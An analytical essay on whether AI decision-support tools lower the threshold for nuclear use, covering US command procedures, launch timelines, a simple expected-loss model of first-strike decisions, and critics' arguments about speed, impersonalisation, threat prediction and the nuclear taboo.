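# Whether AI decision support lowers the threshold for using nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction

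## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI decision support enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse intelligence, forecast what an adversary will do and propose courses of action. Critics argue that this software lowers the nuclear threshold, the level of provocation or perceived danger at which a leader would order the use of nuclear weapons. They say it speeds up conflict, makes killing impersonal, turns defence into the prediction of threats and weakens the norm against weapons of mass destruction. Defenders reply that better information means fewer false alarms and more time to think, so the threshold could stay where it is or even rise. Much of this dispute depends on where the software is used in the process of a nuclear decision and who acts on its output.

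The term "weapons of mass destruction" covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and usually radiological ones, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A United Nations commission drew up that list in 1948 and included any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The destructiveness of these weapons varies enormously. Some chemical attacks have killed fewer people than a single large conventional air raid, whereas one nuclear warhead can destroy the centre of a city. Nuclear weapons also have by far the most elaborate procedures for deciding on their use, and most of the debate about AI and the threshold concerns them. Nine countries now possess them, as Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

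### Deterrence and the fear of a first strike

Deterrence is the attempt to stop an adversary from doing something by threatening harm that would outweigh any gain. A nuclear threat deters a nuclear-armed rival only if the state making it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. States get it chiefly by making some of their weapons hard to find, above all by putting them in submarines. If every nuclear-armed state has it, no state gains much by striking first, and the result is strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or escalating. Because this stability depends on what governments believe, software that adds to a government's fear for its weapons undermines it even if those weapons are safe.

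Missiles in fixed silos, and many of the headquarters that command them, are much easier to find than submarines. One way to avoid losing the missiles on the ground is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before any has landed. The decision to fire then depends on the sensors. According to the Congressional Research Service, American planning in the Cold War gave the president this option. Some analysts want the United States to give it up. They point out that American sensors produced false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and that a president who had launched in response to one within a missile's flight time would have started a global nuclear war. Others answer that a president can always wait, that nobody in the present climate would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that being able to respond either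 promptly or after a delay strengthens deterrence.

### From the sensor to the order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing. The Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Rebuilding on this scale is one reason AI's role in the system has become a practical question.

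If an adversary launched missiles at the United States, infrared satellites in high orbits would detect the launches, and ground radars would track the missiles as they approached. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the data. It relies on what the military calls dual phenomenology, which means using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as a radar and an infrared satellite. A fault or a trick of the light that causes a false reading in one will probably not cause one in the other. The president and senior military leaders then receive an assessment of whether an attack on North America, or on American assets or allies, is under way.

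According to the Congressional Research Service, an emergency conference then links the president with his senior defence advisers, including the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They describe and assess the possible attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always close by carries the Emergency Satchel, or "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of nuclear operations, to prepare an alternative. He identifies himself with codes from a card he carries and sends the order to the Pentagon and to STRATCOM, which readies the weapons for the chosen option. Hardened satellites and relay aircraft are meant to carry the order to bombers, silos and submarines even after an attack has destroyed the command centres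 on the ground.

All of this may have to happen within half an hour, because long-range missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines near the American coast would take perhaps half that. According to estimates reported by the Congressional Research Service, mechanical and administrative steps would use up some of this time, leaving the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

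Many nuclear decisions would allow more time than this. A war in Europe might escalate towards nuclear use over days, or an attack might be small enough to leave time for thought. Because submarines and airborne bombers could survive a first strike, the president could also delay a response. The United States has also never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. These slower decisions depend less on radar and more on intelligence about the adversary's preparations, guesses about how the adversary will respond, and staff work on what each option would achieve. Decision support has more room here because people have time to consult it. It can also affect the decision indirectly. Staff develop the plans in the satchel over a long period in peacetime, and if they rely on a planning tool, the tool will have shaped the president's choice well before any crisis begins.

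### Who may give the order

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". The Pentagon restated it in a 2024 report to Congress. Neither Congress nor any general has to agree, and neither can overrule the president. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Short of disobedience, advisers can stop a launch only by persuading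 the president, so advice matters a great deal in the American system.

Russia's published policy on nuclear deterrence, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, likewise reserves the decision to the president. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly each have a nuclear briefcase, and outsiders disagree on whether the president needs either of the other two to send a valid command. In China, Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, including the nuclear forces. China has not published its launch procedure. Foreign analysts generally suppose that Xi would give the order after some deliberation among the party's top leaders, but they infer this from how the party works in other matters.

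### What counts as decision support

A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker assessments, forecasts or options but does not itself order the use of force. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish decision support from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a drone swarm. An autonomous weapon is not decision support, because it selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. Nor is an automated launch system, which releases nuclear weapons, or hands over the authority to release them, once certain conditions hold.

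The Soviet Union's Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is the closest any state has come to building an automated launch system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Perimeter would monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not connect with the high leadership, automatically transfer launch authority to a lower-level official. This transfer was meant to guarantee retaliation after a successful attack on Moscow, but the decision to launch still rested with a person.

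The line between advising and acting depends on how an organisation uses the software. An alert that says "probable launch, 94 per cent" is decision support when an officer reads it, but not when another machine acts on it. Autonomous weapons get most of the public attention, but Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, observes that military AI today is primarily decision support and that fully autonomous lethal weapons remain a fairly remote possibility. She is concerned about advice arriving in such volume that people have no time to check it.

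Four kinds of software matter for nuclear decisions, and they have quite different records of reliability.

A classifier assigns an image or signal to a category. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes one that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not, and is meant to reduce false tracks. Agahi adds that a classifier could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect from odd readings that a sensor has broken. Machine learning suits such tasks comparatively well, because missiles obey physical laws and militaries have recorded many test launches. But judging whether a detected missile is a test, an accident or the start of a war requires political and military context that, as Agahi notes, the software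 may lack.

Forecasting models estimate the chance of a future event, such as an invasion, a coup or the success of a plan. The basis for relying on them is much weaker. Probasco and colleagues compare such forecasts with weather prediction, which is reliable only about a week ahead despite a vast store of measurements and well-understood physics. Human decisions are less regular and harder to observe, and some uncertainty would remain however much data was collected, just as recording a million coin tosses would not let us predict the next one. Messmer adds that very little data from nuclear crises exists, so a model would have to learn from other kinds of crises and might misread the signals in a nuclear one.

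Planning tools search among possible actions. They match weapons to targets, work out how to resupply an army, or generate complete courses of action for a commander to compare. Older versions long predate current AI, but Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text and answer in text. Companies such as Palantir and Scale AI have marketed military products built on them. The models can summarise reports, answer questions and draft options, and Probasco and her colleagues worry about this breadth. Some demonstrations showed a single assistant identifying enemy units, analysing intelligence, proposing a course of action and then sending commands to an unmanned vehicle. A tool with so many uses is hard to test,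 and its conversational manner encourages users to treat it as a companion.

The table shows roughly what the four would do at each stage of a nuclear decision. Most of the entries are possible uses, and an entry is not evidence that any state has such a tool in service.

| Stage | Classifiers | Forecasting models | Planning tools | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and intelligence | Pick missile tracks out of clutter; spot launchers in satellite images; flag a faulty sensor | Estimate whether troop or missile movements point to a coming attack | Direct satellites and aircraft to the places most worth watching | Translate and summarise reports, messages and news |
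| Assessment | Compare a launch with known missile signatures and attach a confidence score | Project impact points; estimate the adversary's next move | Work out which forces and headquarters an attack would destroy | Draft the written assessment, or argue against it |
| Conference and options | Little direct use | Estimate how the adversary would respond to each option | Match weapons to targets; build an alternative to the prepared plans | Set out the options in plain language and answer the leader's questions |
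| Order and transmission | Detect intrusions or faults in the network | Predict which communication links will fail | Route the order over surviving links | Little direct use, since authentication rests on codes |

### What is publicly known in 2026

The stated US position is that AI will help people in nuclear command, not replace them. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton said as commander of STRATCOM that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop". Congress has also stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Neither statement specifies which AI systems, if any, are already in use.

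In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for software to fuse "massive streams" of video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence into a running picture of threats from missiles and in space. The notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. It also calls for transparent reasoning and for alerts with confidence scores, which could go to an analyst or straight into "automated workflows". As described, the software would combine classification and forecasting, since the Pentagon also wants it to uncover "predictive threat behaviors".

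The published description does not mention nuclear command. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026) relates the project to missile defence, where operators with too few interceptors must decide quickly which missiles to shoot down. A better picture of incoming missiles would plausibly inform nuclear warning eventually, because the two tasks use some of the same sensors, but this is an inference. A call for proposals also shows only what an organisation wants, which may differ from what it gets.

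The reporting on Rhombus Power, a company that sells forecasts to governments, has a similar gap. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* records that Rhombus holds a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making", and that one of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. The magazine concludes from this and other contracts and statements that the AI that supported the campaign against Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. That conclusion may be right, but a contract for strategic decision-making in general does not establish it. The 78 per cent hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about and how many of them would have come true in any case.

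Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some of that work continues, for instance in the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, but they said the department's main effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office business functions. Their ranking is an expert judgement with no published budget breakdown to support it, though it fits what the contracts show. But a slow-moving nuclear decision would rest on intelligence analysis and planning, so AI can reach the president's conference through ordinary staff work even if nobody has installed it in nuclear command.

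Some former officials want to go further. Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control at the State Department, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* in March 2026 that AI "has to be throughout" the nuclear command system because it can help with early warning and detection. He said that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. He was arguing for a policy, not describing existing systems. In the same conversation, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, called the way each country is building AI into its military "a well-kept secret".

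Even less is public about the other nuclear powers. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, as The Straits Times reports in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The public evidence goes no further than such signs. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no verification, so neither side has to show what it has built. No one outside the classified programmes can say confidently whether AI already shapes nuclear assessments.

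### Non-nuclear systems with nuclear effects

AI could also change nuclear risk without being used in a nuclear system. *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office by the European arm of the research institute RAND, examines ordinary military command and control, the processes through which orders and direction reach the forces. It also covers ways of attacking these processes, such as jamming, cyberattacks and strikes on satellites. It defines strategic stability a little more broadly than the nuclear definition does, as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by force, whether by a first strike or by escalating a conflict.

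RAND found that AI and better sensors can speed up operations and improve decisions, and that command networks spread over many nodes can strengthen deterrence by helping a defender respond. But these networks also give an attacker more places to strike. They depend on commercial cloud services, satellites and undersea cables that armed forces do not control, and disrupting them is relatively cheap and hard to trace. If a government doubts that its command network and means of retaliation would survive an attack, it has an incentive for pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that an attack is imminent. RAND judges the present balance of trends "potentially destabilising" and says that the benefits "may be outweighed". A survey of trends cannot support a much firmer conclusion, because it does not measure how any government would behave.

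The way the United States builds its networks strengthens the argument. The Congressional Research Service reports that defense officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional communications and have sought to use commercial systems in future nuclear command. It also reports that they have warned that an attack on nuclear command assets would be highly escalatory. If the two kinds of network share satellites or software, an adversary trying to disrupt only an army's AI-assisted planning might also damage the nuclear warning system, and the government under attack would have to guess which one the adversary meant to hit.

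## What lowering the threshold means, and the argument that AI does it

A government that has to guess whether an adversary meant to hit its nuclear forces may come closer to launching because it thinks the danger has grown, even though it is no more willing to use nuclear weapons than before. Writers on AI often call this a lower nuclear threshold, and they use the same term for several other changes that work differently. These changes should be assessed separately because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

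### Four meanings of a lower threshold

Strictly speaking, a threshold falls when a leader comes to accept nuclear use at a lower level of provocation or danger. For example, a president's threshold has fallen if he would once have launched only after a nuclear explosion on his own territory but would now launch after heavy losses to conventional missiles. Governments sometimes announce such changes. According to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Russia's revised doctrine of November 2024 puts more emphasis on attacks from air and space as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly includes drones. SIPRI links this to Russian concern about drone incursions during the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces have used AI-enabled drones against bomber bases and an early-warning radar.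 But a published doctrine is weak evidence of what a leader would actually order, because it may be partly bluff.

A leader's estimate of the danger can also rise without making him more willing to use the weapons at a given level of danger. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50 per cent will carry it more often if the forecasts become gloomier, even though his rule hasn't changed.

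Or the leader may have less time to check the estimate. A false alarm that officers would have recognised within twenty minutes is far more dangerous if they have only five.

Lastly, leaders may have to consider nuclear use more often. If AI makes governments more willing to start or join conventional wars, there will be more crises in which somebody raises the nuclear option, even if leaders handle each one as cautiously as before.

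All four changes make nuclear use more likely, which is presumably what most critics care about. But only a change in what the leader will accept lowers the threshold in the strict sense.

Recent statements of the risk tend to mix these meanings. Garcia (2026) writes in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that AI in early warning, intelligence analysis and missile defence "could threaten nuclear assets", create several pathways to miscalculation and crisis instability, and lower the threshold for nuclear use during a conflict. She seems to regard miscalculation and the lower threshold as different things, since she lists them separately. But she then describes leaders who feel compelled to authorise a response pre-emptively, before they fully understand the situation, which is a shortage of time. She does not say which meaning she intends, so a reader would have to choose one before testing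 her claim.

### The threshold for going to war

Garcia also warns that AI could lower the threshold for going to war. This is a different threshold, which a leader can cross without coming close to using nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and neither used them.

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) is mainly about the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller complain that scholars and diplomats concentrate on AI that selects targets in a war already under way and neglect AI that helps a government decide whether to start one. They find some signs of change. At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, sixty-one states supported a "Blueprint for Action" that lists a lower threshold of conflict among the risks. Erskine and Miller consider the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war imminent and inevitable,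 but concede that their proposal "remains speculative".

A lower threshold for war raises the nuclear danger, because more wars involving nuclear-armed states would mean more crises in which a leader might consider nuclear use. But the threshold for nuclear use need not fall with the threshold for war. A government whose AI gives it a large conventional advantage may be readier to start a war because it expects to win without nuclear weapons. The losing side, however, could become readier to turn to them. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, relays the argument that if autonomous weapons tilted the conventional balance, a nuclear-armed adversary might threaten nuclear use to avoid defeat. Such threats are a form of nuclear signalling and may never lead to a launch. SIPRI expects a state that believes its conventional forces are inferior to be more inclined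 to use nuclear weapons.

### A simple model of the decision

A small model makes it easier to see where AI might enter. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a leader believes that a nuclear attack is coming with probability *p*. He can wait or strike first. If he waits, he loses *A* if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't. If he strikes first, he loses *S* for certain. *S* includes both the retaliation he expects from whatever weapons the adversary has left and the moral and political consequences of having started a nuclear war.

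The expected loss from waiting is *p* × *A*. The leader therefore strikes when *p* × *A* is greater than *S*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *S*/*A*. This ratio is his threshold, the probability of attack above which he strikes first.

Let *A* be 100, and let *S* be 80, made up of 50 for retaliation and 30 for moral and political losses. The threshold is then 0.8. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 0.7 expects to lose 70 by waiting and 80 by striking, so he waits. The table compares his position with two others.

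| Case | *p* | Retaliation | Moral and political cost | *S* | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0.8 | Waits |
| Moral and political cost falls | 0.7 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0.6 | Strikes |
| Estimate of danger rises | 0.85 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 0.8 | Strikes |

If the moral and political penalty falls from 30 to 10, the threshold drops to 0.6, and the same leader with the same information now strikes. If instead a new intelligence assessment raises *p* to 0.85, he also strikes, but his threshold is unchanged. An outside observer could not tell from the first strike alone which of the two had happened.

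Deterrence works by raising the retaliation term. If the adversary's forces are secure enough to push *S* above 100, the threshold exceeds 1, and even certainty of attack would not justify striking first.

Time matters, though it is not in the formula, because it lets a leader check his estimate of *p*. Suppose a first alert puts *p* at 0.85, above the threshold of 0.8, and a second, independent sensor detects 95 per cent of real attacks but wrongly reports an attack in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. If the second sensor confirms the attack, *p* rises to about 0.99. If it shows nothing, *p* falls to about 0.23 and the leader waits. When the first alert is false, a leader with time for this check would strike in 5 per cent of cases rather than in all of them.

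More frequent crises raise the overall chance of nuclear use even if leaders behave as before in each one. If each crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear use, five crises carry a combined chance of nearly 5 per cent, and ten carry nearly 10 per cent.

The model leaves out a great deal. Leaders have other choices, such as dispersing their forces, telephoning the adversary, or absorbing an attack and then retaliating. They may also use nuclear weapons for reasons other than fear of a nuclear attack. SIPRI mentions halting a major conventional offensive and pressing an adversary to end a war. In the model, *S* is the same whether or not the attack was really coming, although a leader who destroyed a country that had planned nothing would surely face worse moral and political consequences. The adversary is also making a similar calculation. If each side knows that the other has become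 quicker to strike, each has reason to raise its own *p*, which can make both quicker still. Frightened people with ten minutes to decide may not weigh expected costs at all.

The terms also vary between countries. SIPRI notes that a state may hesitate to use nuclear weapons on a neighbour because fallout could reach its own territory, which would raise *S* for India and Pakistan. But missiles between neighbours arrive sooner, which leaves less time for checking. A finding about AI's effect on American decisions might therefore not hold in South Asia.

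### The argument in four premises

The critics' case consists of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Speed: AI decision support shortens the time between the first sign of danger and the moment when a leader must decide.
2. Impersonalisation: leaders who rely on software lose some of their sense of the victims and of personal responsibility for their deaths.
3. Threat prediction: software leads governments to act on estimates that an adversary will attack, before any attack has begun.
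4. Erosion of the norm: reliance on software weakens the nuclear taboo, the norm that using nuclear weapons, above all first, is illegitimate whatever its military value.

Conclusion: AI decision support makes leaders readier to use nuclear weapons.

This is a composite, and its supporters do not all accept the same parts of it.

Speed is the most commonly given reason. Garcia cites it, as do Erskine and Miller. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), fears that machines will push combat to a pace that human decision-makers cannot control or even comprehend. Tamburrini is more qualified. He considers the hope that automating early warning will give people more time to think, but objects that officers must still check the machine's output, because even a rare false alarm could be catastrophic, and the checking may use up the time saved. He therefore doubts that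 automation would help, which is a weaker claim than saying that AI leaves leaders worse off.

Johnson is the main source for impersonalisation. He argues that support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" if they replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition, particularly if planners come to see them as a cure for human error. He also cites psychological research in which people harmed others because an authority figure told them to, and suggests that officers may begin to treat AI as such an authority. This extrapolates from research on people obeying other people, and it concerns operators more than heads of government. Erskine and Miller argue that people who mistake fluent software for a reasoning agent may imagine that it can bear the blame, which would let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". A leader could feel less responsible and still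 have a vivid sense of the victims, so the two parts of impersonalisation need separate evidence.

Johnson also makes the fullest argument that threat prediction could lower the threshold. He says overconfidence in AI's ability to predict escalation and judge intentions could embolden a state to do something provocative that it would otherwise have thought too risky. SIPRI doubts such predictions because intentions are far harder to predict than physical events, and Probasco and colleagues give much the same reason. Tamburrini's worry about false positives is a separate one, because it concerns systems that detect a launch supposedly under way, whereas threat prediction concerns attacks that nobody has yet begun.

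The norm premise has the least support. Garcia warns of "the erosion of moral and legal boundaries that limit the use of force". Erskine and Davis, as described by Erskine and Miller, argue that a state with AI embedded throughout its bureaucracy may become worse at institutional learning, and therefore less responsive to foreign censure and less likely to observe international limits on going to war. Both claims are about force in general, so they apply to nuclear weapons only by extension. SIPRI does discuss the nuclear taboo, but its point is that AI systems cannot recognise the taboo or weigh the moral consequences of escalation. That does not mean the people reading their output will stop recognising it, and a president might well overrule advice he found monstrous.

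### Where each premise enters the model

Threat prediction affects *p*, the leader's estimate of the danger. Speed affects how thoroughly he can check *p* before acting. Impersonalisation and erosion of the norm both reduce the moral and political part of *S*.

In the model, then, only impersonalisation and erosion of the norm lower the threshold in the strict sense. They overlap, so it would be easy to count the same effect twice. One way to avoid this is to divide the 30 points of moral and political penalty into what the leader would feel himself, say 15, and what others would do to him, such as condemning his country or abandoning an alliance with it. Impersonalisation reduces only the first amount, so a leader who feels nothing for the victims may still fear isolation. Erosion of the norm reduces both, because a norm works through conscience as well as through other people's reactions.

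A system that predicts threats can increase the number of first strikes even if its forecasts are right on average. Imagine ten very severe crises in which a leader without AI can only guess at the adversary's plans. He puts *p* at 0.5 each time, which is below his threshold of 0.8, so he always waits. Now suppose an AI system puts *p* at 0.9 in five of the crises and at 0.1 in the other five. The average is still 0.5, but the leader strikes five times. If the forecasts are accurate, about nine in ten of those strikes forestall a real attack. If the system is overconfident, and the true chance is 0.6 when it reports 0.9, about four in ten hit an adversary that was not going to attack. Johnson makes a similar point when he says that misplaced confidence could remove the uncertainty that makes defence planners cautious.

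To show that AI lowers the threshold in the strict sense, by making leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons, the critics need the premise about impersonalisation or the one about erosion of the norm. Evidence of faster decisions or alarming forecasts, however strong, is not enough by itself. To show that AI makes nuclear use more likely, they need only one of the four premises, because each describes a separate route to that outcome. Refuting one premise therefore weakens this broader conclusion without disproving it.

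The conclusion also rests on an unlisted assumption that the harmful effects outweigh the helpful ones. Johnson himself says that AI could make false warnings and unauthorised launches less likely, reduce errors caused by fatigue and bias, and improve the flow of information enough to give commanders more time in a crisis. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that scholars in this field are generally careful to say that the net effect is not inherently negative. In the model, a system that correctly lowers *p* during a false alarm can prevent a strike, just as an overconfident system can cause one.

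Most of the argument also assumes that leaders defer to the software. The usual reason for expecting this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Threat prediction would not affect a leader who ignored every forecast, but an adversary's AI could still shorten his time to decide, even if his own staff used none.

The four premises omit another route, the one behind Garcia's sentence about threatened nuclear assets. If AI helps a state find an adversary's hidden missiles and submarines, that state may expect less retaliation, which reduces *S*, while the adversary has more reason to fear a first strike. Whether this would happen depends on how well those forces can hide, and the route does not involve impersonalisation or the prediction of intentions.

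### The kind of escalation each premise would produce

SIPRI distinguishes three kinds of nuclear escalation. Escalation is deliberate if a state intends it. It is inadvertent if a state did not expect its action to escalate the conflict, probably because it did not realise the action would cross a rival's threshold. It is accidental if it results from a mistaken or unauthorised action.

If decisions became more impersonal and the norm against nuclear use weakened, the result would be deliberate escalation. A leader may understand the situation well and still use nuclear weapons because he has come to find the consequences acceptable, so better sensors would not stop him.

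Speed would mainly cause accidental escalation, for example when a leader launches because of a false alarm that nobody had time to investigate. It could also cause inadvertent escalation if hurried staff approve a planning tool's list of conventional targets without noticing that one of them also serves the adversary's nuclear forces.

Threat prediction fits under more than one heading. SIPRI treats a pre-emptive strike on an adversary that seems about to attack as deliberate escalation, because the state judges that it has more to gain than to lose by striking. But SIPRI also lists judgements based on faulty information among the ways misperception leads to nuclear use. A leader who launches because of a wrong forecast fits both descriptions, since he meant to strike but was mistaken about the reason. A forecast can also lead to inadvertent escalation if a government that expects an attack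 puts its forces on alert as a precaution and the adversary mistakes the alert for preparation to strike.

These differences affect how much each premise matters for a given country. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, so a hurried misjudgement could lead to a launch almost immediately. SIPRI expects less risk of this in France, which has no policy or capability for launch on warning, and in China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Separate storage gives officers time to discover a false alarm. It protects much less against deliberate escalation, because a leader who has decided that nuclear use is acceptable can wait for forces to fit the warheads.

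## Speed: whether AI leaves leaders less time

Storing warheads apart from their launchers gives a government more time to decide but makes its forces less ready. Supporters of AI decision support hope that software can provide extra time with less loss of readiness. If a computer can interpret satellite and radar data in seconds, officers and leaders can spend the minutes saved on thinking. Critics reply that the adversary will have fast software too, so each side will use the time it saves to act sooner, and neither will have longer to think.

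Both claims could be true, because they mostly concern different decisions. AI might give leaders extra minutes to decide after a missile launch, when the missile's flight time fixes the total time available. In the war or crisis before a launch, the two sides set the pace themselves, and competition might push them to decide faster.

### The minutes in a missile attack

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives a minute-by-minute schedule for an American response to a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer and campaigned against keeping missiles ready for immediate launch. His schedule is one expert's reconstruction and has no official standing. The last column of the table is an inference from what each step involves and is not part of Blair's schedule.

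| Minutes after launch | Step | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust | Almost nothing, since the satellite must first see the exhaust |
| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the threat and report how confident they are | Some of the three minutes |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach | Little, because people have to get to a telephone |
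| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options | Perhaps some of the explaining, with a clear display |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and teams confirm the attack | The processing of radar data, but not the wait for missiles to come within range |
| 10–17 | The president receives updates, consults and decides | The comparison of options, but not the judgement |
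| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves his identity with codes | Almost nothing |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon formats and transmits the order | A little |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, set targets and unlock the missiles | A little |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos, spread over five minutes | Nothing |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | Nothing |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to decide. He cannot take much longer if he wants to launch the land-based missiles before the warheads arrive, because the steps after his decision take another ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for detection, assessment and the conference as well as the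 decision. The submarine figure matters less because hidden submarines need not fire before the warheads land, and Blair has them starting to fire at minute 35.

A serious objection to the claim that AI leaves leaders less time for nuclear decisions is that faster software on either side does not change a missile's flight time. Weapons that are hard to detect shorten the warning more than AI does. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast to escape detection for their whole flight. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required from the Institute for Defense Analyses, likewise says that American sensors are poorly placed to detect cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring gliders.

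The fixed flight time also limits how much time AI can give leaders. Chambers and colleagues conclude that in a large attack even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes". Blair's schedule suggests why. If software did the warning teams' assessment instantly, it would save three minutes, raising the president's time from seven minutes to ten. That is a large gain in proportion, but his briefing would begin about six minutes after launch, and the radars would still detect nothing until minute 10 at the earliest. He would spend the extra time with only the satellite's evidence.

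Some of the delay has nothing to do with computing. According to Blair, advisers have sometimes failed to join the emergency conference in time, in both exercises and real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Sending orders in haste is also dangerous. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

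### What a second sensor is worth

Extra minutes matter mainly because new evidence can arrive in them, so their value depends on how good the second sensor is. In the earlier example, the first warning made an attack 85 per cent likely, which is odds of about 5.7 to 1. With a better second sensor than before, seeing nothing could be 50 times likelier if there is no attack than if there is one. If that sensor sees nothing, the odds are divided by 50 and fall to about 0.11 to 1, a probability of about 10 per cent. A leader who must decide before the second sensor reports has only the 85 per cent estimate.

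The simple model of the decision, with its loss of 100 for suffering an attack and 80 for striking first, can be used to value the check. Suppose the second sensor misses 2 per cent of real attacks and never reports a false one, which gives the ratio of 50. Without the check, the leader strikes, because the 0.85 probability of an attack is above his threshold, and he expects to lose 80. With the check, he holds back in the 15 per cent of cases where no attack is coming, and loses nothing. In another 1.7 per cent of cases, the sensor misses a real attack and he loses 100 instead of 80. His expected loss falls to about 68. The check has to come before the order because, as NTI points out, nobody can countermand a launch order if the alarm turns out to be false.

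Blair's schedule leaves time for this check, because the radar data arrives between minutes 10 and 15 and the president has until minute 17 to decide. AI would prevent the check only if it led him to decide before the data arrived, for instance because he had already seen a confident recommendation.

It could also make the check worthless. The ratio of 50 holds only if the two sensors go wrong independently. If one program interprets the data from both, a single flaw might make it mistake noise for a missile in each, and the second report would then seem to confirm the first. Chambers and colleagues recommend that the United States keep relying on several independent sources. They think it could prioritize reducing false alarms over gaining a little more warning time.

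Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini doubt that early-warning AI would save any time (*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, 2026). Tamburrini argued in 2023 that checking the machine's output might use up the minutes gained, and the new paper explains why checking would be slow. An officer cannot tell from a high accuracy rate in tests whether a particular alarm is one of the rare mistakes. Machine-learning systems also make errors that a person looking at the same data would easily avoid, as researchers have found by constructing inputs that fool them. And an officer who wants to know why the system raised the alarm may not get an explanation he can understand.

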